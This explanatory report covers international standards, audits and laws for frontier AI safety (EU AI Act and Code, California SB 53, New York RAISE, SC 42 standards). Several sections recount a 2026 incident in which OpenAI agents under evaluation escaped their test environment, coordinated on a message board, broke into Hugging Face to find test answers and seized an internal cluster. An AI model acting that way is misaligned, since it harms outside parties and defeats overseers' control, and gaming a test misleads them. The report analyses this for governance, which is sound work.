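# International standards and compliance mechanisms for frontier AI safety

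## Standards, audits and the other parts of a compliance system

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. Examples include the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write software, work through scientific problems and operate computers over long tasks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it trails the best by no more than a year on a broad set of capability tests, so an unchanged model can drop out of the class as newer ones improve. Several laws instead define the class by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Brundage and colleagues point out that compute indicates danger less directly than capability does, but developers know how much compute they used.

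A company can train a model in one country, run it in data centres in a second and sell access to it in dozens more. The model can cause harm in any of these countries, whether because someone misuses it or because it acts outside its instructions. National laws mostly apply only within a country's borders, so a country with no frontier developer depends on checks that others carry out under foreign laws. The practical problem behind international standards for frontier AI is how to get one country to accept a check made in another.

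In July 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were running as agents, which act on a computer by themselves, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applied only once a model was released would not have covered it.

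### Eight words that people confuse

Laws are binding, and the state enforces them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls legislation and government regulation "hard law". It uses "soft law" for standards, certifications, codes of conduct and statements of principle, which come mostly from companies, non-profits and standards bodies. A code of practice can fall between the two. Signing the European Union's code for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the code explains in detail how a developer can meet mandatory duties that the EU AI Act states broadly.

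A technical standard is a published document, agreed by a recognised body, on how to do, measure or manage something. Under the World Trade Organization's definition, reproduced in ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022), compliance with a standard "is not mandatory"; the trade term for a compulsory specification is a technical regulation. A standard becomes binding only when a law or contract requires it, so international standards for AI are not, by themselves, rules that everyone must obey.

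A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which capabilities it treats as dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and what it will do when a model reaches them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which extra safeguards or a halt become necessary. Some laws now require developers to write and publish a safety framework, but largely let them choose the thresholds.

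An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. OpenAI's cybersecurity test was an evaluation. An audit is a broader, independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what that team had seen. Testing the model would not have revealed this gap in the leaders' knowledge, but an auditor could have asked who was watching the test environment.

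The two main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish a common vocabulary for this work, *Conformity assessment* (2020). Its definition of an audit is broader than the one above because it includes a company's internal audits. Under this definition, the requirements must be set before the audit so that the auditor knows what information to collect. This condition matters a good deal for AI because, without an agreed requirement, an outside expert can still write a useful report but cannot report that the developer conforms.

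Certification is an independent body's statement that a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. Accreditation is an accreditation body's statement that a laboratory, auditor or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. ISO does not issue certificates, so a firm that advertises itself as "ISO certified" was certified by another body. *Conformity assessment* is the umbrella term for any procedure that shows whether someone has met a requirement, from a laboratory test to a full audit.

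### Who checks whom

The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies assessments by the assessor's relationship to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks itself. Work by an outside consultant still counts as first-party if the provider controls the consultant. A second-party assessor, such as a hospital group trying out a model before buying it, has a user's interest in the result. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

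Government testers are hard to place in this scheme. ISO/IEC lists regulators that apply product law on the public's behalf as an example of second parties, whereas Brundage and colleagues treat pre-release testing by the British and American government institutes as third-party assessment. The label hardly matters at home but might matter abroad. A state that tests a model built by one of its own leading companies is independent of the company, but another government may doubt that the state is disinterested.

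The organisations involved are of five main kinds:

- Developers train frontier models and hold most of the information about them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the largest.
- Standards bodies write technical standards by agreement among their members. ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42.
- AI safety and security institutes are government bodies that test models and work on methods of testing. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), neither of which is a regulator.
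- Independent evaluators are private groups, such as METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, that test models or examine developers' practices, usually with access that the developer has agreed to give.
- Regulators enforce the law. In the European Union this is the Commission's AI Office; in the United States, for the frontier-AI laws passed so far, it is state authorities.

### Five links, and an electric kettle

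A working compliance system has five parts that depend on one another: a requirement, evidence that someone has met it, a competent assessor to judge the evidence, a consequence for failure, and acceptance of the result abroad. For example, even a flawless test report will not get a product into a foreign market if nobody trusts the laboratory that produced it.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell an electric kettle in several countries. The requirement it must meet is an international safety standard for household appliances, which many countries have adopted as their own. The standard specifies how much current may leak, how hot the parts that people touch may get, and what has to happen when the kettle boils dry.

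To get evidence that the kettle meets the standard, the manufacturer applies to a national certification body, which has a laboratory test the kettle and then issues a certificate with the test report. The IECEE is the IEC's system for electrical equipment. NEMA's *IECEE CB Scheme*, an older guide to it from the American electrical manufacturers' association, describes a rule that the certification body must arrange the testing within a month of the application.

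The scheme depends on trust in its laboratories, which IECEE's *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019) attributes to peer assessment: other members of the scheme have assessed the competence of each laboratory and each certifier. Some of the testing takes place on manufacturers' premises. IEC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 605 testing laboratories in the scheme and 2,101 "client testing facilities", which are manufacturers' own laboratories that the scheme has authorised. Tests on a manufacturer's premises can therefore be recognised if outsiders have approved the arrangements. This matters for AI because much of the testing will have to happen inside the developer.

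If later kettles turn out to be unsafe, the body that issued the certificate can suspend or withdraw it. According to the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a certificate is not a legal guarantee, but a manufacturer that loses one can lose its customers too, and a regulator can separately order the kettle off the market.

The last link makes the scheme international. Certification bodies in the other member countries accept the certificate and the test report, so the manufacturer need not start again in each market. IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* states the ideal as "one product, one test, one mark, where applicable", where the qualification allows for remaining national differences. The IEC reports 54 member countries, 95 national certification bodies and 134,387 certificates issued in 2025. The testing firm Nemko gives almost the same total in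 *The CB Scheme statistics for 2025 now available*, with growth of 7.4% on the year before. Manufacturers in countries outside the scheme can use it too. The scheme took decades to reach this size, having started before it became part of the IEC in 1985.

### Where the chain is weak for frontier AI

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026, identifies four duties common to all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. Frontier AI still lacks a measurable limit like the one on a kettle's leakage current. Developers must have a procedure, but they still mostly decide for themselves how good a model has to be at breaking into computers before they must stop. The published international standards do not supply such a limit. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an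 organisation manages its AI work, and ISO/IEC TS 42119, a series on testing AI systems, began to appear only in 2025. There are also many documents to choose from, and Faveri and colleagues describe companies that are unsure which principles and standards to follow and which firms to hire to check them.

There is plenty of evidence, but most of it is shallow or comes from the developers themselves. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers usually grant deeper access by private contract, and they can influence what the assessor examines, when, and what the assessor publishes. Evidence about a model also goes out of date. Every kettle on a production line should match the sample tested in the laboratory, but developers keep changing their models and the software around them, so Brundage and colleagues warn that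 an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

Testing frontier models also differs from testing appliances because the test itself can harm outsiders, as it did in the July breach. OpenAI had deliberately run the models without the safeguards of its public products to measure the most they could do. A compliance system for frontier models therefore needs safety requirements for the tests as well as for the models.

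Recognised assessors are even scarcer. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and a body to oversee them, modelled on the American board that supervises the auditors of listed companies. ISO/IEC 42006 already sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. The competence it requires is useful, but it does not equip a certifier to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

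Independence is a separate difficulty, even with capable assessors. In an update to its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) announced a third-party assessment by METR and Redwood Research, and the two groups published their own 91-page analysis. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. By OpenAI's own chronology, agents left the first note on the message board on 12 May, gained internet access on 26 May and took control of one of OpenAI's internal computing clusters on 19 July. All three dates fall outside that window, as do many of the missed warnings mentioned in the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). To its credit, OpenAI published these facts itself, but for those weeks the public is relying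 largely on the company's own account.

Some laws now carry penalties. The usual sanction in the appliance trade, withdrawing a safety certificate, is not available because no accredited body certifies that a particular frontier model is safe. After the breach, OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed some of its training runs. It reported these steps as its own response, and another company might have responded differently.

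Acceptance of test results abroad is the weakest part of the system. By CSIS's count, CAISI has agreements to test models from five American developers before release, but these bind only CAISI and the developers, and give no other government a reason to treat the results as its own. Countries and states also disagree about whether outside evaluation should be compulsory. Illinois requires it, while California and New York ask developers only to disclose whether they used it. Members of the electrical scheme can accept one another's certificates because they work from shared standards and have inspected one another's laboratories. Frontier AI has only parts of either in place, so a mutual recognition agreement signed today would cover very few results.

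## What current laws and codes require of frontier developers

A government can rely on a check made under another country's law only if the two laws demand roughly the same thing. Three sets of rules for frontier developers are now similar enough to compare duty by duty. The EU AI Act puts duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and its Code of Practice spells out those duties. California's SB 53 is the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely, often word for word. South Korea and China also regulate advanced models, but in different ways.

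The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Act applies from 1 January 2027. Congress could still override both state laws. CSIS describes a draft federal bill of June 2026 that would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years.

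### Whether the rules apply

All three laws identify frontier models mainly by training compute. The current text of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, sets the EU threshold at 10^25 operations (FLOP). Above that figure, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The California and New York thresholds are ten times higher, at 10^26.

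A developer can estimate its compute before training begins with a standard approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens (fragments of words or other data) that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used.

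A model with 200 billion active parameters (2×10^11) trained on 30 trillion tokens (3×10^13) uses about 6 × 2×10^11 × 3×10^13, or 3.6×10^25 FLOP. The EU presumption applies to it, but California's trigger of 10^26 FLOP is almost three times as high. The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so another 6.4×10^25 FLOP of such training would bring the model to the trigger. The approximation covers only the original training run, so it understates the total for models that go through a lot of reinforcement learning.

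In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 computing operations. Most safety duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York uses the same two tiers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models.

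The number of models covered is hard to determine. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The first figure is probably too low. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide that METR published for laboratory staff, treats Google and Anthropic as subject to California law as well, yet neither developed any of the three models. Developers seldom disclose their training compute and outsiders have to guess at it, so in practice California depends on developers to declare that its law covers them.

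The EU threshold is less rigid. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model lacks the relevant capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria that include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*.

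### How compute triggers age

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to get more out of the same compute. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A capability that needed 10^26 FLOP then needs 10^26 ÷ 3², or about 1.1×10^25, two years later. A developer could use a ninth of the compute to match the first model that crossed California's threshold, and SB 53 would not apply to the new model. The EU presumption would still cover it, but about a month later, an equally capable model could be trained with too little compute to trigger the presumption.

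Nobody knows the precise rate of algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. Halving every eight months is close to a threefold gain each year. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI (2020) had earlier estimated a halving every sixteen months for image recognition.

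| Compute needed halves every | What a 10^26 FLOP capability needs two years later | Above the EU trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6×10^24 | No |
| 8 months | 1.3×10^25 | Barely |
| 14 months | 3.0×10^25 | Yes |
| 16 months | 3.5×10^25 | Yes |

Under all of these estimates, the compute needed for the capability falls below California's threshold within two years. The estimates differ only in how long it stays above the EU's. They are an imperfect guide for law because they track general performance at predicting text or recognising images, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill, such as finding security flaws, could fall faster or more slowly.

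Training-compute triggers also become too broad over time, because models well behind the frontier pass 10^25 as training budgets grow. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* describes the safety chapter as relevant to a "small number" of providers, and that will stop being true unless the Commission raises the figure or accepts many challenges. These triggers also don't count the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it gets more computing time, and the Code tells developers to consider this when they assess risk.

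Lawmakers have also tried tests other than compute alone. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, added a training cost of $100 million to the compute threshold. A Michigan bill uses only cost, covering developers that spend more than $5 million on a model and more than $100 million across their models in a year. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model that reportedly cost only about $6 million. Revenue, which California uses for its upper tier, is easy to verify but excludes a well-funded company with no sales yet. Capability is closest to what matters, but a developer cannot measure it until the model exists.

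This last problem explains why laws still use compute thresholds despite their flaws. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but poorly on the third. The EU uses a compute figure as a first filter and can also designate models that fall below it. This looks sounder than using a compute figure alone, though it depends on the regulator noticing a dangerous small model in time.

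### The risks a developer must assess

The AI Act requires the providers it covers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 55, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider can show compliance by following the Code or a harmonised standard, and otherwise has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Kodama and Chen cite Meta as a company that declined. The Commission expects companies that decline to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and warns that these companies may face more requests for information.

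Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories must always assess four risks, which Kodama and Chen summarize as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capability, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. They must also look for other systemic risks, using sources such as past incidents and tests of similar models. For each risk, they must write scenarios of how harm could occur, run evaluations, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a probability distribution or just a word such as "moderate", so two signatories could both comply and still produce estimates that can't be compared.

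California and New York require large developers to address a narrower set of dangers under the heading of "catastrophic risk". It has to be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
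- a cyberattack, or conduct amounting to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form does not count. California's list omits manipulation, so a model's ability to run a mass deception campaign could require assessment in Europe but not in California.

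However, the American laws may go further on internal models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Signatories of the Code commit to lighter assessments throughout development, but the full assessment is due before a model goes on sale, and the OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never going to be sold. SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It does not define "internal use", so a developer might argue that a test run does not count.

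### Thresholds, safeguards and the decision to proceed

For each listed risk, a signatory of the Code must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer might, for example, place a model that speeds up a skilled hacker in one cyber tier and a model that can break into a well-defended network alone in the next. The signatory must justify the line between tiers, outline the safeguards each tier requires, and estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. It must also leave a safety margin in case testers miss some of what a model can do or safeguards prove weaker than they looked.

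SB 53 requires much less. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including how it defines and assesses its thresholds. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten topics but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. It reports that the frameworks often don't explain why a threshold is set where it is, or how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. Without that link between results and harm, a "high" rating may describe quite different dangers at different companies.

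Under the Code, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if its assessment finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is the most demanding rule in any of the three texts, although the developer writes its own criteria for "acceptable". The main outside check on those criteria is that the AI Office can read the reasoning.

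Neither American statute contains a similar rule. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but CSIS notes that legislators removed the ban. California and New York instead require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company publishes a promise to halt at a certain threshold, it can face a civil penalty for breaking that promise. An awkward side effect is that developers who promise more take on more legal risk. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the new threshold does not have to be as strict as the old one.

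Safety mitigations limit what people can get a model to do, while security mitigations protect the model from theft or unauthorised release. The Code's examples of safety mitigations include filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. These mitigations must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. For security, a signatory must name the attackers it is defending against, including at least outsiders and insiders. Kodama and Chen note that the insider threat includes a model copying itself out of the company. The Code's security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one already free to download. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they secure unreleased models and then to do what they described.

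All three texts also cover company governance, but in very different depth. Under the Code, the person who monitors risk should have no responsibility for research or products, and a board committee or an independent body should oversee the work. SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers and to pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. This requirement is aimed at the kind of gap that opened between OpenAI's staff and its leaders before the July breach, though a quarterly digest would probably have come too late. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

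### What the developer publishes and files

Under the EU system, most of the detail goes to the regulator. Signatories give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of approving it, and a Model Report by the time they release the model. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can file the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version that already justifies the release. The full report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It contains all relevant evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. It also describes how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months. Signatories generally have to update the reports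 for their most capable models every six months. They have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk.

California requires large developers to publish their whole safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. The report summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

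New York also requires large developers to register. Each must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, naming its main owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. Developers share the office's running costs. The office can also write rules requiring further disclosures, so the law could become more demanding without a new vote in the legislature.

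Governments outside these jurisdictions can read everything that California makes developers publish, but this material contains little detail. The Model Report would be far more useful to a foreign safety institute, but EU law treats it as confidential.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to systems that exceed a compute threshold the government sets by decree, currently 10^26 FLOP, and also meet conditions on how advanced and how risky they are. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. These steps resemble Europe's, but the Korean rules give far less detail on which capabilities count as dangerous.

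China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China and exclude in-house research. China does not single out frontier models by compute. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Much of this process concerns prohibited content, so a foreign regulator would learn little from a Chinese filing about whether a model could help build a weapon. A voluntary national framework, which Chinese authorities revised in September 2025, covers weapons and loss of control.

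### Where the texts agree and where they part

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute trigger | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Adjustment to the trigger | Developer can contest; Commission can designate smaller models | Main duties only above $500m revenue | As California |
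| Risks | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, loss of control, and others the developer finds | Weapons, autonomous attacks and crimes, loss of control, above a set scale of harm | As California |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers with reasons and a safety margin | Developer describes its own | As California, "in detail" |
| Halt if risk is too high | Yes, on the developer's criteria | Only if its framework promises one | As California |
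| Regulator receives | Full framework and Model Report | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | As California, plus a disclosure statement |
| Public receives | Summaries where necessary | Framework and transparency report | As California |

The EU column's entries on thresholds, halting and disclosure come from the Code, so they bind signatories only because those developers committed to it.

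CSIS finds that the laws and codes agree on how to govern a model but differ on what to govern. It attributes the agreement more to a small circle of people working on several texts at once than to Europe exporting its rules. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, backed SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that wrote the Code. Marta Ziosi, the lead author of the comparison of company frameworks, was a vice-chair of another group. Companies in the same few cities lobbied on all of the texts.

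The Code and SB 53 overlap enough to save developers work. METR (2025) published an example of a framework that marks which passages derive from the Code and which from SB 53, so one document can serve both. But using one document for both does not mean that one regulator will accept the other's verdict. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident-reporting duty, but this does not extend to foreign rules or to SB 53's other duties.

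The two American statutes and the Code all allow for common standards. The statutes require large developers to describe how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks, and the Code lets signatories rely on such standards where they cover its provisions. If a standard set out how to measure a cyber threshold, a developer could cite the same measurement in the EU, California and New York.

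### Whether the laws only codify existing practice

A common view is that these laws mostly codify what the leading companies were already doing. Legislators in California and New York largely agreed. Both statutes contain a finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and at the 2024 Seoul summit companies had promised to publish such documents. Bills that went well beyond industry practice also did badly. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes that duty.

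According to the same finding, not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. Ratings that CSIS collected support this. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. SaferAI gave the highest-rated company 34% for the maturity of its risk management. Both groups campaign for stricter safety, and SaferAI's score depends heavily on what it considers ideal, so the count of firms that reported testing is stronger evidence.

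For California and New York, the claim is about right on what frameworks contain, but it leaves out the change in their legal force. Before 2026, a company could ignore its framework or quietly rewrite it and face only criticism. Now a large developer in California must comply with its framework, publicly explain material changes, and report to the state on models it uses only internally.

The claim that the rules describe current practice fits the Code less well. The Code requires written reasons for each threshold, a safety margin, and estimates of likelihood and severity, the sort of thing that Ziosi and colleagues found missing or only implicit in the companies' frameworks. It also requires companies to give a regulator raw test samples, which goes even further beyond those frameworks. Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence against the claim too. Meta already had a safety framework and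 would have given up little by signing a description of current practice, but it might have objected to the Code's chapters on copyright or transparency instead.

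## How technical standards for frontier AI are written

California and New York require large developers to describe how they use international standards, and the EU's Code lets signatories rely on them. But few usable standards exist for frontier models. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said on a panel in New Delhi in February 2026 that regulation had already referred to standards "that do not yet exist" (transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules*, 2026). She said her company had not invested heavily in standards before but now needed them to comply.

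The missing documents could come from SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, or from its European counterpart, JTC 21. Both work by agreement among national delegations, which takes years. Several newer projects, some backed by AI companies, are trying to move faster.

### From proposal to publication in SC 42

SC 42's members are countries, each represented by its national standards body. It has 45 participating members and 25 observers, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 Oxford paper by Roberts and Ziosi. Participating members are expected to vote on drafts, and each has one vote. Companies have no vote, but their employees sit on national committees and in the expert groups that write the text.

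A new standard usually starts with a proposal from a national body, although SC 42's secretariat and some partner organisations can also make one. The ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rulebook, require two-thirds of the participating members that vote to approve the proposal, and at least five participating members to commit experts to the work. The experts write a working draft. National bodies then comment on a "committee draft" and later vote on a "draft international standard".

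A single consultation or vote on a draft standard can take more than two months. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps produce, lists two recent examples. SC 42's consultation on the committee draft of ISO/IEC 42007, on certification schemes for AI systems, ran for ten weeks from 20 November 2025. The vote on the draft of ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, ran for twelve weeks from 24 November. Writing the text and answering comments take up most of the remaining time, and a further vote may follow if the text changes. Roberts and Ziosi say the whole process takes 18, 24 or 36 months.

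Consensus here means that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantive point, but it does not require unanimity. To pass the main vote, a draft needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative. Abstentions do not count. If all 45 participating members voted and nobody else did, 12 negative votes would block a draft. If 15 of those members abstained, 8 would be enough.

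Standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that abstentions are common. Members from the Global South often abstain because they have taken less part in the work, while richer countries send larger delegations. Some interviewees added that big technology companies place experts on several national committees, which lets a company influence several countries' votes even though it has no vote itself. A small delegation can still affect a text, though this depends more on tactics than on formal rules.

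SC 42 also has two faster routes to a standard. A fast-track procedure can take an existing standard straight to the main vote, and an approved outside organisation can submit its own specification, known as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS). By July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was preparing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

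### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 ask of a developer

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines. To be certified, a company must adopt an AI policy, say who is responsible for what, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and choose controls. It must also audit itself, have managers review the results and correct any failures. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic among the companies that have begun to use the standard, though they describe take-up of international AI standards in general as low.

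The certificate applies to the organisation, not to any particular model. The organisation chooses its own objectives, and the auditor checks that it has a working system for pursuing them.

ISO/IEC 23894 contains guidance on risk management but no requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it. Any organisation can adapt the guidance to its own context, according to the catalogue description from INCITS, the American committee for information technology standards.

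Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Following ISO/IEC 23894, it would first decide how to measure the likelihood and consequences of that harm, and how to combine them into a level of risk. It would then identify how the harm could occur, estimate the risk by more than one method, compare the estimate with its criteria and choose safeguards. Top management would be accountable for the result, and a separate body would oversee how management handles the risk.

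This procedure is sensible, and parts of it are stricter than the companies' own safety frameworks. The standards require companies to commit enough staff and money to risk management, but Ziosi and colleagues note that most frameworks do not explicitly do so. The frameworks also rarely discuss the limits of the developer's knowledge. They mention "red-teaming", or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, both as a way to discover new risks and as a way to test safeguards, but do not always say which they mean.

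The standards also have gaps for frontier models. Ziosi and colleagues find that ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO 31000, on which it is based, do not explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents, and that risk standards rarely mention testing by outsiders. They also lack the quick early tests that some developers use to decide when a model needs a deeper examination. An organisation using these standards is also supposed to set its criteria with an intended use in mind. A hospital can do that when it buys software to read X-rays, but the developer of a model that customers use for almost everything has no single use to consider.

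Frontier AI still lacks the numerical risk limits that some other industries have. Aviation, for example, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, while AI developers' thresholds mostly describe scenarios to avoid. A developer could follow ISO/IEC 23894 exactly and still set a far looser threshold than a competitor does.

### The European route

In Europe a technical standard can have legal effect. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard that matches duties in a law. If the Commission accepts the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard in the full legal sense. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that AI systems developed to such a standard have a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that they meet the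 matching duties.

The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to their joint committee, JTC 21, whose November 2025 plenary had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. ETUC describes a long series of checks. Each standard needs an "Annex Z" that matches its clauses to articles of the law, and the Commission assesses a draft before it goes out for public comment, known as the Enquiry. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews the text again after publication, before deciding whether to cite it.

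JTC 21 is adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but 42001 does not cover all of the AI Act's requirements for quality management, so the committee wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for compliance with the Act. A company selling in Europe may therefore need both standards, or may drop 42001.

The first deadline, April 2025, passed without the standards. A new request moved it to August 2026, the month in which the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing, were due to start. Commission officials at the November plenary attributed the delays mainly to a shortage of technical expertise. Most drafts were still some way from publication a month later:

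| Draft | Position in December 2025, from ETUC's newsletter |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | In public enquiry until 22 January 2026 |
| Risk management | Drafters working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry expected on 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry expected on 11 February 2026 |
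| Conformity assessment | Draft due, with enquiry planned by February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Full redraft after criticism from the Commission |
| Datasets; bias | Working drafts still to come |

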